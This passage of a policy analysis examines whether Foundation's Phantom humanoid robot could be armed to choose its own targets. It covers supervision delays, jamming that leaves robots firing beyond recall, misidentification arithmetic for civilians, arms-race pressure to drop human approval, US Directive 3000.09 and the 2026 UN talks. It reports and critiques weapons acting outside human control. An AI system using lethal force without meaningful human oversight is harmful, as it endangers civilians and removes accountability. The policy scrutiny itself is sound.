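*Assess* means checking whether the person is dead, wounded or unhurt after the shot. A wounded fighter who drops the weapon and stops fighting is no longer a lawful target, so a second shot needs a new decision.

| Step | A person approves | A person supervises | No person takes part |
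|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software marks the figure on the operator's screen | Software marks the figure on the supervisor's screen | Software marks the figure |
| Identify | Software suggests an answer and the operator judges it | Software classifies the figure and the supervisor may disagree | Software classifies the figure |
| Decide | No answer means no shot | No answer means a shot | Software applies limits that people set beforehand |
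| Fire | Only after approval | Unless the supervisor stops it in time | As soon as the conditions are met |
| Assess | The operator must approve another shot | The robot may fire again unless stopped | The robot may fire again, and people find out later |
| If jamming cuts the link | The robot cannot fire | Depends on the design | The robot carries on, and nobody can call it back |

Supervision can offer much less control than it seems to. Suppose the robot gives its supervisor three seconds to object. If the video and the stop command take a total of 0.3 seconds to travel, noticing the alert takes one second and pressing the button takes half a second, the supervisor has 1.2 seconds to work out whether the object is a crutch.

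With the same delays, a one-minute limit would leave the operator about 58 seconds to approve or refuse a shot. That is plenty of time if the operator is already watching and the link works, so Pathak's own example is a weak reason to remove the person. The case for doing so is stronger when there are only seconds to act, as in a scenario on algorithmic targeting on The Cove, an Australian Army website, where the time to authorise an attack "is measured in seconds".

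Jamming can cut the link between the robot and its human supervisor. A designer can make the robot hold its fire whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy can disarm it with a radio jammer. If the robot may keep fighting, the supervisor can no longer veto its attacks, and a weapon with a human on the loop becomes an autonomous one during combat.

Drone makers have a partial workaround. *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how a pilot can fly a drone remotely and switch it to autonomous mode once the target has been identified. If the drone then takes ten seconds to reach a tank, it strikes ten seconds after the human decision.

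That method would not help a Phantom much inside a building. If it lost contact at the front door and searched for ten minutes, it could meet people no operator had seen. It would also miss any news, such as that friendly soldiers had entered by the back door. Foundation could let it defend itself or the soldiers with it while cut off, and otherwise make it withdraw. But even this would require software to recognise an attack correctly.

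### Weapons that already fire without approval

Horowitz argues that many objections to autonomous weapons ignore what modern militaries already use. The usual example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The crew switches it to automatic when they expect an attack, because a fast missile may leave no time to approve each burst.

The gun is a precedent for Pathak's argument about speed, but its job is far easier than a Phantom's would be. A missile skimming towards a warship looks very different from almost anything else on radar, cannot surrender, and has no civilian use. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that autonomy is not new, and that the urgent issue is that militaries are using modern AI in a much wider range of situations than earlier, more bounded systems faced.

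In a February 2026 test, Scout AI gave its software more autonomy than the gun had. According to Time, the company told the software where a blue enemy vehicle had last been seen. Seven AI agents then sent out ground and air vehicles, which found the target and destroyed it without further human involvement. A person had still chosen the target, and a blue vehicle on a test range is easier to recognise than a fighter in a house full of people.

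The closest precedent for a robot that chooses people to kill is a Ukrainian drone test from about mid-2024, made public on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarising Matthew Sparkes's report in New Scientist, says that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and adds that the drones cut their own communications link and used onboard AI to search for targets.

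Drones in Ukraine often finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots, but in this test nobody had picked a target for the drones beforehand.

The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government in Kyiv has not confirmed it. He has some reason to advertise what his drones can do. He also wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for that stage. But admitting to a test that many people would condemn carries some risk for him, and nothing he describes is beyond the technology of 2024. The test probably happened, but the two deaths are less certain, because with the link cut, confirming them would have required another drone overhead or a later search of the ground.

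Even if every detail is accurate, the test is weak evidence that an armed Phantom could be trusted in a town. The drones were told to destroy everything, an instruction that works only where everyone present is an enemy. They did not have to tell soldiers from civilians, which is the hardest part of the job Foundation plans for the robot.

### Fewer dead soldiers, but perhaps more wars

The main argument for armed robots is that they could be lost in place of soldiers. Pathak told the BBC that they could enter and search buildings, where chokepoints such as doorways and stairs can be lethal. They would also keep working when exposed to radiation and chemical or biological agents.

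Critics answer that leaders would find it easier to start a war if they expected few of their own soldiers to die. Van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told the BBC that autonomous weapons lower the barrier to warfare. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities told Time, "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." The magazine gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where the United States might hesitate to send a crewed ship through but be willing to send an uncrewed submarine. China might be more willing to sink the submarine than a crewed ship. Each step would seem safe, but together they could lead to a war that neither side would have started with crews at risk.

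Robots could reduce the number of soldiers killed in each war but also make wars more frequent, so the net effect depends on the size of each change. If robots halved soldier deaths per war but governments fought three times as many wars, total soldier deaths would rise by 50 percent. Nobody has good evidence for either number. Civilians could be worse off even if fewer soldiers died, because replacing the attacking soldiers with robots doesn't make the people under attack any safer.

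LeBlanc expects humans to leave the battlefield altogether. He told Time that battles between robots would become "an economic conflict", which he thought was for the better. But the side that ran out of robots first would have to surrender or send people to fight machines, and Ukraine did not surrender when it ran short of other weapons.

A Phantom that waits for an operator's permission to fire keeps a soldier out of danger just as well as one that fires by itself. It may lose more gunfights because it is slower, but the army would then lose a robot rather than a soldier. The objection that robots make wars easier to start also applies to both versions. Autonomy saves additional soldiers only when waiting for permission would get someone killed, or when jamming would make a robot that needs permission useless and soldiers would have to go in instead.

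### Precise weapons and mistaken targets

Pathak argues, in Politis's summary, that humanoids would be more precise than aerial bombing. The argument is plausible, though limited, because a bomb that kills one fighter on the second floor may bring down the whole house, and a rifle bullet would not.

But a precise weapon can still hit the wrong person. Bombing is also only one alternative to using robots. An army that would otherwise have sent soldiers gains no precision from robots unless the robots identify people at least as well as soldiers do.

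Ryan Gariepy, the Clearpath co-founder who wrote the 2014 pledge, doubts that they can. He asked whether people would let a robot handle all their email. "The technology is not ready yet," he told Duncan. "They fail in unexpected ways." Griffin, the humanoid researcher, told the BBC that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or by putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

The mistakes in those cases let soldiers go unnoticed. Even a system that sounds accurate can also often mistake civilians for combatants. Suppose 1 person in 20 in a town is a combatant and the robot's software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. Among 2,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 combatants and wrongly flag 95 of the 1,900 civilians. Half of the 190 people it flagged would be civilians.

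The result depends heavily on who is in the area:

| Combatants among the people present | Accuracy for each group | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 in 5 | 95% | 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 68% |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 84% |

The same software could therefore do well in a trench and terribly in a market. This also helps explain why automatic guns are acceptable on ships, where nearly every object that behaves like an incoming missile is one. Albergotti asks what accuracy society should demand, and contrasts a weapon that hits its intended target 99.9999 percent of the time with one that does so 90 percent of the time. Such a standard would also have to cover how often the intended target is the right one in different surroundings.

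More evidence can reduce the share of civilians among those flagged. If a second check is also right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it flags about 90 of the 95 combatants and 5 of the 95 civilians. The civilian share falls from 50 percent to 5 percent.

The second check is hard to make independent. If the first program mistakes a crutch for a rifle in a dim corridor, a second one given the same image may well do the same. A different kind of evidence, such as a report from soldiers who have watched the house all day, would help much more.

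A human check is valuable for the same reason, but only if the person has the time and information to disagree. Suppose the system flags 95 combatants correctly and 95 civilians wrongly. An operator who approves all the combatants and rejects four out of five civilians would leave 19 civilians among 114 approved targets, or one in six. A hurried operator who rejects only one in ten civilians would leave about 86 among 181, or nearly half, even though both arrangements have a human in the loop. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) raises this concern about the AI systems that already suggest targets in Gaza and Ukraine, where it is unclear whether human approval ensures meaningful judgement.

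A robot's one real advantage here is that it can wait. A soldier who holds fire until an armed stranger shoots may be killed, while a robot may only need repairs. By waiting, the robot could see whether the stranger puts the object down or opens fire, and very few civilians would open fire. This weakens the case for Pathak's exception when only the robot is in danger. Firing early makes sense only if someone else's life depends on it, and then the software has to identify both the attacker and the person under attack.

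The robot's human shape could make it harder to tell civilians from attackers. Van Rooijen finds the shape "extra worrying" because civilians may misread a machine that looks familiar. Somebody who has met friendly humanoids in shops might walk up to a Phantom to ask for help, and the robot's software could classify them as an attacker if they kept approaching after a warning. Pathak, however, told Euronews he saw no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones or ground robots.

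This risk is small while few people have met a humanoid robot, but it will grow if the civilian market does. An army could reduce it with bright markings or a loud warning, but either would reveal a robot that is supposed to scout a building unnoticed.

### Deterrence and the pressure to automate

The deterrent force that Pathak described to the BBC would have hundreds of thousands of humanoids. In his interview with Time, LeBlanc compared giant robot armies to nuclear weapons and expected them to cancel out each side's advantage. "World war is bad," Pathak said in the same article, "but I think a cold war is genuinely a good thing," because it forces everyone to innovate quickly. He wanted both China and America to have humanoid robots.

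A large robot army might well prevent an invasion by making it look harder. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, though, because those deter by threatening damage to cities that no government can accept. Robots appeal to governments because they are expendable, and LeBlanc expected robot battles to be about money. A leader who fears only an expensive defeat has less reason to hold back than one who fears a nuclear attack.

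Rivals are also unlikely to stay evenly matched. David DeCosse, who studies the ethics of war at Santa Clara University, called the competition a "race to the bottom," according to eWeek. He was responding to the argument that America must arm robots because China will.

Pathak's tapering rule would add to the pressure. If two armies' robots take two seconds to aim and then wait another five for an operator's approval, an army that drops the approval will fire five seconds earlier and win most of the encounters. The other army then has a strong reason to do the same, even if both would have preferred to keep people in control. Kavanagh calls this a "slippery slope" and points out that neither side can easily see how much autonomy the other allows. Verifying that an enemy's robots wait for permission would be much harder than counting them.

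Small Wars Journal warns of a battlefield "flash crash", named after the sudden stock market falls that trading programs can cause by reacting to one another. If one robot fires by mistake at a border, robots on the other side could fire back within a second, before any officer learns that the first shot was an accident. This danger is greatest during a tense peace, when a deterrent is supposed to work.

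### Human error and responsibility for a death

Soldiers make terrible mistakes, and some commit crimes. Supporters of armed robots argue that a machine without fear or fatigue would show more restraint than soldiers do. According to Duncan, an American official similarly told delegates at the United Nations in 2026 that "human judgment and control in armed conflict are often flawed".

It is fair to compare the robot with real soldiers, who also make mistakes. If frightened soldiers mistook 10 percent of civilians for fighters and a robot mistook only 5 percent, using the robot would save lives. But both would have to be tested in the same streets and light, against the same kind of enemy, and no such test of the Phantom is public.

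A robot's error can also spread more widely than a soldier's. An exhausted soldier who misreads a gesture makes one mistake, and the soldier next to him may stop him. If 10,000 robots run the same software, all of them may misread that gesture until engineers find the fault.

Critics also ask who would be to blame. DeCosse told NBC Bay Area that when a robot kills, "responsibility gets diminished in a problematic way". Suppose a commander sends an autonomous Phantom into a house after scouts report that it contains only fighters, and the robot kills a child. The commander relied on a reasonable report, and the engineers tested the software properly, but nobody had thought of that situation. Perhaps nobody was careless enough to punish, though a soldier who fired the same shot would at least have had to explain it.

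Horowitz answers that the commander who ordered the attack remains responsible. This works well if the commander knew how the robot would behave in such a house, but less well if the robot fails in the unexpected ways Gariepy describes, since it seems unfair to blame someone for what no one could have foreseen. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, proposes basing the use of these weapons on certification, authority, restriction and accountability. To apply this, an army could name, before each mission, the officer who certified the robot for that kind of place and the one who authorised its use there.

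LeBlanc compared the Phantom to a shotgun, which he said was terrifying in the hands of a criminal but could be "a godsend" in the hands of a sheriff. The comparison fits a robot that needs permission to fire, because the operator is responsible for each shot, much as the sheriff is. It doesn't fit an autonomous robot, which would choose the target itself instead of leaving that choice to the person using it.

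Some critics would object even if the robot made fewer mistakes than people and somebody was always legally responsible. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Time that the issue is human dignity, since machines "are not moral or legal agents" and will never understand the ethics of what they do. If robots really do kill fewer civilians, his objection will seem weak to anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters most, but people who share it may accept more deaths to keep the decision in human hands.

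Establishing responsibility also requires evidence. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check whether an attack was lawful. A Phantom could store its recordings on board, but investigators would have to recover the robot. If it burned or the enemy captured it, the only account of the attack might come from the survivors.

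## The rules on weapons that choose their own targets

No treaty bans robots that choose whom to shoot, and American policy does not require a person to approve each shot. An armed Phantom would still have to meet the rules that cover every weapon, and the US military would have to approve the robot before using it. The strictness of the approval process depends mostly on whether an operator or the robot picks the targets.

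### The laws of war inside a house

Anyone who sends a Phantom into combat has to follow the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. These laws place duties on states and people, not machines (Al-Monitor, 2026). A commander can therefore break the law by sending a robot where it cannot fight lawfully.

The rule of *distinction* allows attacks on fighters but not on civilians. Since 2023, the Pentagon has told commanders in its law-of-war manual to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. A Phantom built to that standard and searching a house ahead of soldiers would hold its fire whenever its software was unsure. Someone has to decide how confident the software must be before the robot fires. If the software's confidence scores are accurate and the robot fires at people rated 60 percent likely to be fighters, two in five of them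 will be civilians.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a gunman is standing in front of a thin wall with a family behind it, a rifle bullet could pass through him and the wall and hit the family. Whether the shot is lawful depends partly on the military advantage of killing him, which is greater if he is pinning down a platoon than if he is running out of the back door. The robot's cameras might not show which he is doing, and it would have information about the family only if somebody had supplied it. A commander could make part of this judgement beforehand by forbidding shots towards certain rooms, but would need to know the layout of the house.

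The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians. What is feasible depends on the danger to the attacker's soldiers, so the law arguably requires more patience from an army that sends a Phantom than from one that sends people.

Attackers must also call off an attack if they learn that the target is not lawful. A commander cannot do that while jamming blocks communication with the robot. Either the robot has to detect that the target's status has changed, or the commander should have set a time limit short enough to make such a change unlikely.

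### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that this is a legal obligation for many states. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews anyway, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

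A remotely operated Phantom with an ordinary rifle would probably pass legal review easily, since armies already use both rifles and remotely operated guns. Lawyers reviewing a robot that selects its own targets would have to examine its software and the places where it would fight. They might clear it for use in a bunker that holds only soldiers but not in a block of flats.

The review also has to cover later changes to the robot. Small Wars Journal notes that military institutions designed their procedures for hardware, not for a software update that arrives a week after delivery and greatly expands what a weapon can do. The Phantom would be an extreme case if soldiers could use 60 demonstrations to teach it new ways to use a weapon, because the robot in the field would then behave differently from the one the lawyers reviewed.

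An army could require a new review after every change that affects how the robot finds or attacks people. But that would delay fixes to software that had already mistaken civilians for fighters.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012, and Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the 2023 version as the first major update.

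The US directive on autonomous weapons uses the usual definition of such a weapon, which Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic quotes in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. The directive allows these weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon rules require human judgement over the use of force, but they do not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might study a house, conclude that only fighters are inside, set a ten-minute limit and order the robot in. The commander would have exercised judgement, and officials would have to decide whether it was enough. Time magazine therefore overstated the rules when it said they required a human "green light" for each engagement, and Foundation's promise to follow them commits it to less than Time's readers would have thought.

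American practice is stricter than the directive. Small Wars Journal reports that under current US concepts of operation, a person makes the final decision to attack, while AI may help find and prioritise targets. But commanders could change that practice without a change to the directive.

The United States defends the word "appropriate" by saying it is deliberately flexible. In the Lieber Institute's example, a system that shoots down drones in a dangerous area may need less human input at the time than a munition circling over a city. This reasoning supports close human control of the Phantom, because searching a house where civilians may live is much more like using the munition over a city.

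Requiring a person to approve every attack doesn't guarantee careful judgement either. The same article describes reports that Israeli operators spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10 percent. At that speed, one operator could review 180 targets in an hour and would need to catch about 18 mistakes.

### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

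Senior Pentagon officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The second approval depends partly on tests, which must show that the weapon is reliable and effective "under realistic conditions", according to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. For a Phantom meant to search houses, that should mean tests with smoke, broken stairs and people playing civilians.

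The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. Another covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A Phantom that chose people to shoot would fit neither exemption, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

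It is hard to tell how strict the review is. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), found no weapon known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had since. Developers may have avoided the review by keeping a person in control of targeting, or the Pentagon may have reviewed weapons in secret.

It is also unclear how the directive's scope applies to a humanoid. GlobalSpec, a library of technical standards, reproduces a clause that excludes "unarmed, unmanned platforms". That makes sense for a cargo vehicle, which cannot shoot unless somebody mounts a gun on it. But a Phantom that the Army bought to carry ammunition could pick up and fire a rifle if its hands were good enough and somebody had taught it how. The Pentagon would need to decide whether the review applies when it buys such a robot, when it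 installs the shooting skill, or only when the robot is holding a weapon. Reviewing the robot when the skill is installed would be most sensible, because that is when it becomes able to use a weapon.

The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Pathak has offered the Department of Homeland Security robots to watch the southern border, and the directive would not apply there. Police and border agents work under domestic limits on the use of force, which are generally tighter than the laws of war.

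### The rewrite of the directive

In July 2026 Duncan reported that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive. The department does not appear to have issued the new version by early December, so the 2023 text still applies.

The Pentagon's January memo, which apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement, does not seem to have replaced the directive. Articles published by the Lieber Institute in May and Small Wars Journal in August both treated the requirement as current policy. They are not independent confirmation, because Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, wrote one and co-wrote the other. But the Pentagon would also have had less to rewrite in July if the January memo had already replaced the directive.

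In June, President Trump told the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In his national security memorandum, he told them to "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and blamed earlier presidents for making it too hard for troops to get new technology.

That instruction could lead to modest or large changes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Clearer definitions could help with a robot that carries supplies one day and fires a rifle the next. If the Pentagon removed the senior review or extended the exemptions to weapons that target people, that would matter far more to Foundation.

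The Pentagon is creating offices to buy and use these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. In the autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for establishing it. These changes could make the Pentagon more interested in buying from Foundation, but they do not exempt the Phantom from any review.

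### Limits set by suppliers and by Congress

In spring 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, sought a contractual guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's AI model, Claude, to power fully autonomous weapons, because the company considered it too unreliable for life-and-death decisions. Duncan reports that officials demanded the right to use Claude for "any lawful purpose" and branded Anthropic a security risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the September ruling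 still stood in mid-November. A robot maker that demanded similar guarantees would now have to consider the risk of losing its military business.

OpenAI kept working with the Pentagon and said it had secured protections against the use of its technology in autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute, OpenAI's agreement refers to the Pentagon's existing requirements for human control, so the protection could weaken if the Pentagon changes them, unless the contract fixes the current wording. In July OpenAI added that it would not support systems that use force unless they had "appropriate levels of human authorization" and operated within limits that people had set. A commander's order to search one house for ten minutes might satisfy both conditions, even if the robot then chose whom to shoot.

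Neither company's limits would necessarily affect the Phantom. Foundation develops its own model to control the robot's movements, and Pathak thought the company could adapt a freely available language model. A supplier has little practical control over a model once a customer has downloaded it.

After the Anthropic dispute, Senate Democrats tried to write limits into the annual defence bill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York warned that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest limits she proposed. In its bill, the committee instead told the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force.

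That wording would permit an autonomous Phantom, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without choosing each target. It would also make it harder for an officer to blame the software afterwards. This was the text in July. It could not bind the Pentagon until the House and Senate agreed on a final bill and the president signed it.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

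In 2023 a group of government experts was given three years to work on weapons that choose their own targets. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) repeats the group's mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The experts could draft parts of an agreement but could not decide whether it would be binding. They were to finish by the end of 2025 if possible and report to a review conference in November 2026.

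At the group's March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. It argued that the laws of war already require human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it. Duncan reports that an American official also said the group should not develop a standard that "stigmatizes innovation and hampers technological progress".

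The disagreement matters for a robot like the Phantom because "good faith" describes the commander's state of mind, and an officer can honestly trust an unreliable robot. A requirement for control would also cover what the officer could see, understand and stop. Human Rights Watch objected when negotiators deleted a passage saying that the effects of these weapons should be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. Foundation would find that standard hard to meet with a neural network trained on demonstrations, because even its engineers may not know why the robot classified one man as a fighter and another as a civilian.

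UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted much stronger rules. He had earlier set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement, according to the radio station WZDM. In a July speech in Geneva, he said, "Some decisions must remain forever human," and again called for a ban.

The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records the reactions. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental and said it included a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia welcomed the report but saw no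 convincing reason for new prohibitions, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

### How the November conference ended

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Most of the governments there initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

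| When | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

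Løvold supports a treaty, so he had reason to be disappointed, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. The expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Both accounts blame Russia and the United States, though Løvold describes Russia as the main obstacle on the last night. The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had earlier worked to weaken the text and favoured voluntary norms, but Løvold does not say it rejected the final compromises.

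The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. The wording shows some progress, because the experts are now asked to draft the instrument itself rather than only elements of it. But the hardest question is open, and Russia or the United States can still block a binding answer in 2028.

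The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a treaty on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members.

Those states could negotiate somewhere else, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, neither of which the United States joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop the American military from using an armed Phantom, but it could prevent sales to countries that joined and make allies reluctant to fight alongside the robot.

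### What an armed Phantom needs approval for now

Foundation's first weapons test would need less permission than any other step in its plan. Directive 3000.09 governs the Pentagon, so a private company can test a robot on a private range without the senior review, even if the robot picks its own paper target. Approval becomes important when a government wants to buy or use the weapon.

| Step | Approval needed as of December 2026 |
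|---|---|
| Foundation fires a gun from a Phantom on a private American range | No special approval for robots, but ordinary gun and safety laws apply |
| The Pentagon tests a Phantom that carries supplies | A contract and safety checks, but no review under Directive 3000.09 |
| The Pentagon buys a Phantom that shoots only at targets an operator selects | A legal review and the usual weapons approvals, but no senior review |
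| The Pentagon begins formal development of a Phantom that selects people to shoot | Senior review, unless the deputy secretary waives it |
| Troops receive that version | A legal review and a second senior review, which the deputy secretary can also waive |
| The robot fires in combat | A commander's authority and the rules of engagement, but not necessarily a person's approval of each shot |
| Foundation sends an armed Phantom abroad | Normally an American export licence, plus the receiving country's permission |

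Foundation could therefore run its 2027 test with a remotely operated gun long before anyone in government had to judge whether the robot can tell a fighter from a civilian. It could also sell the Pentagon a remotely operated version first and add automatic targeting later through a software update. Under the current directive, that update should send the robot back for senior review, but only if the officials who manage the robot treat the update as a new weapon.
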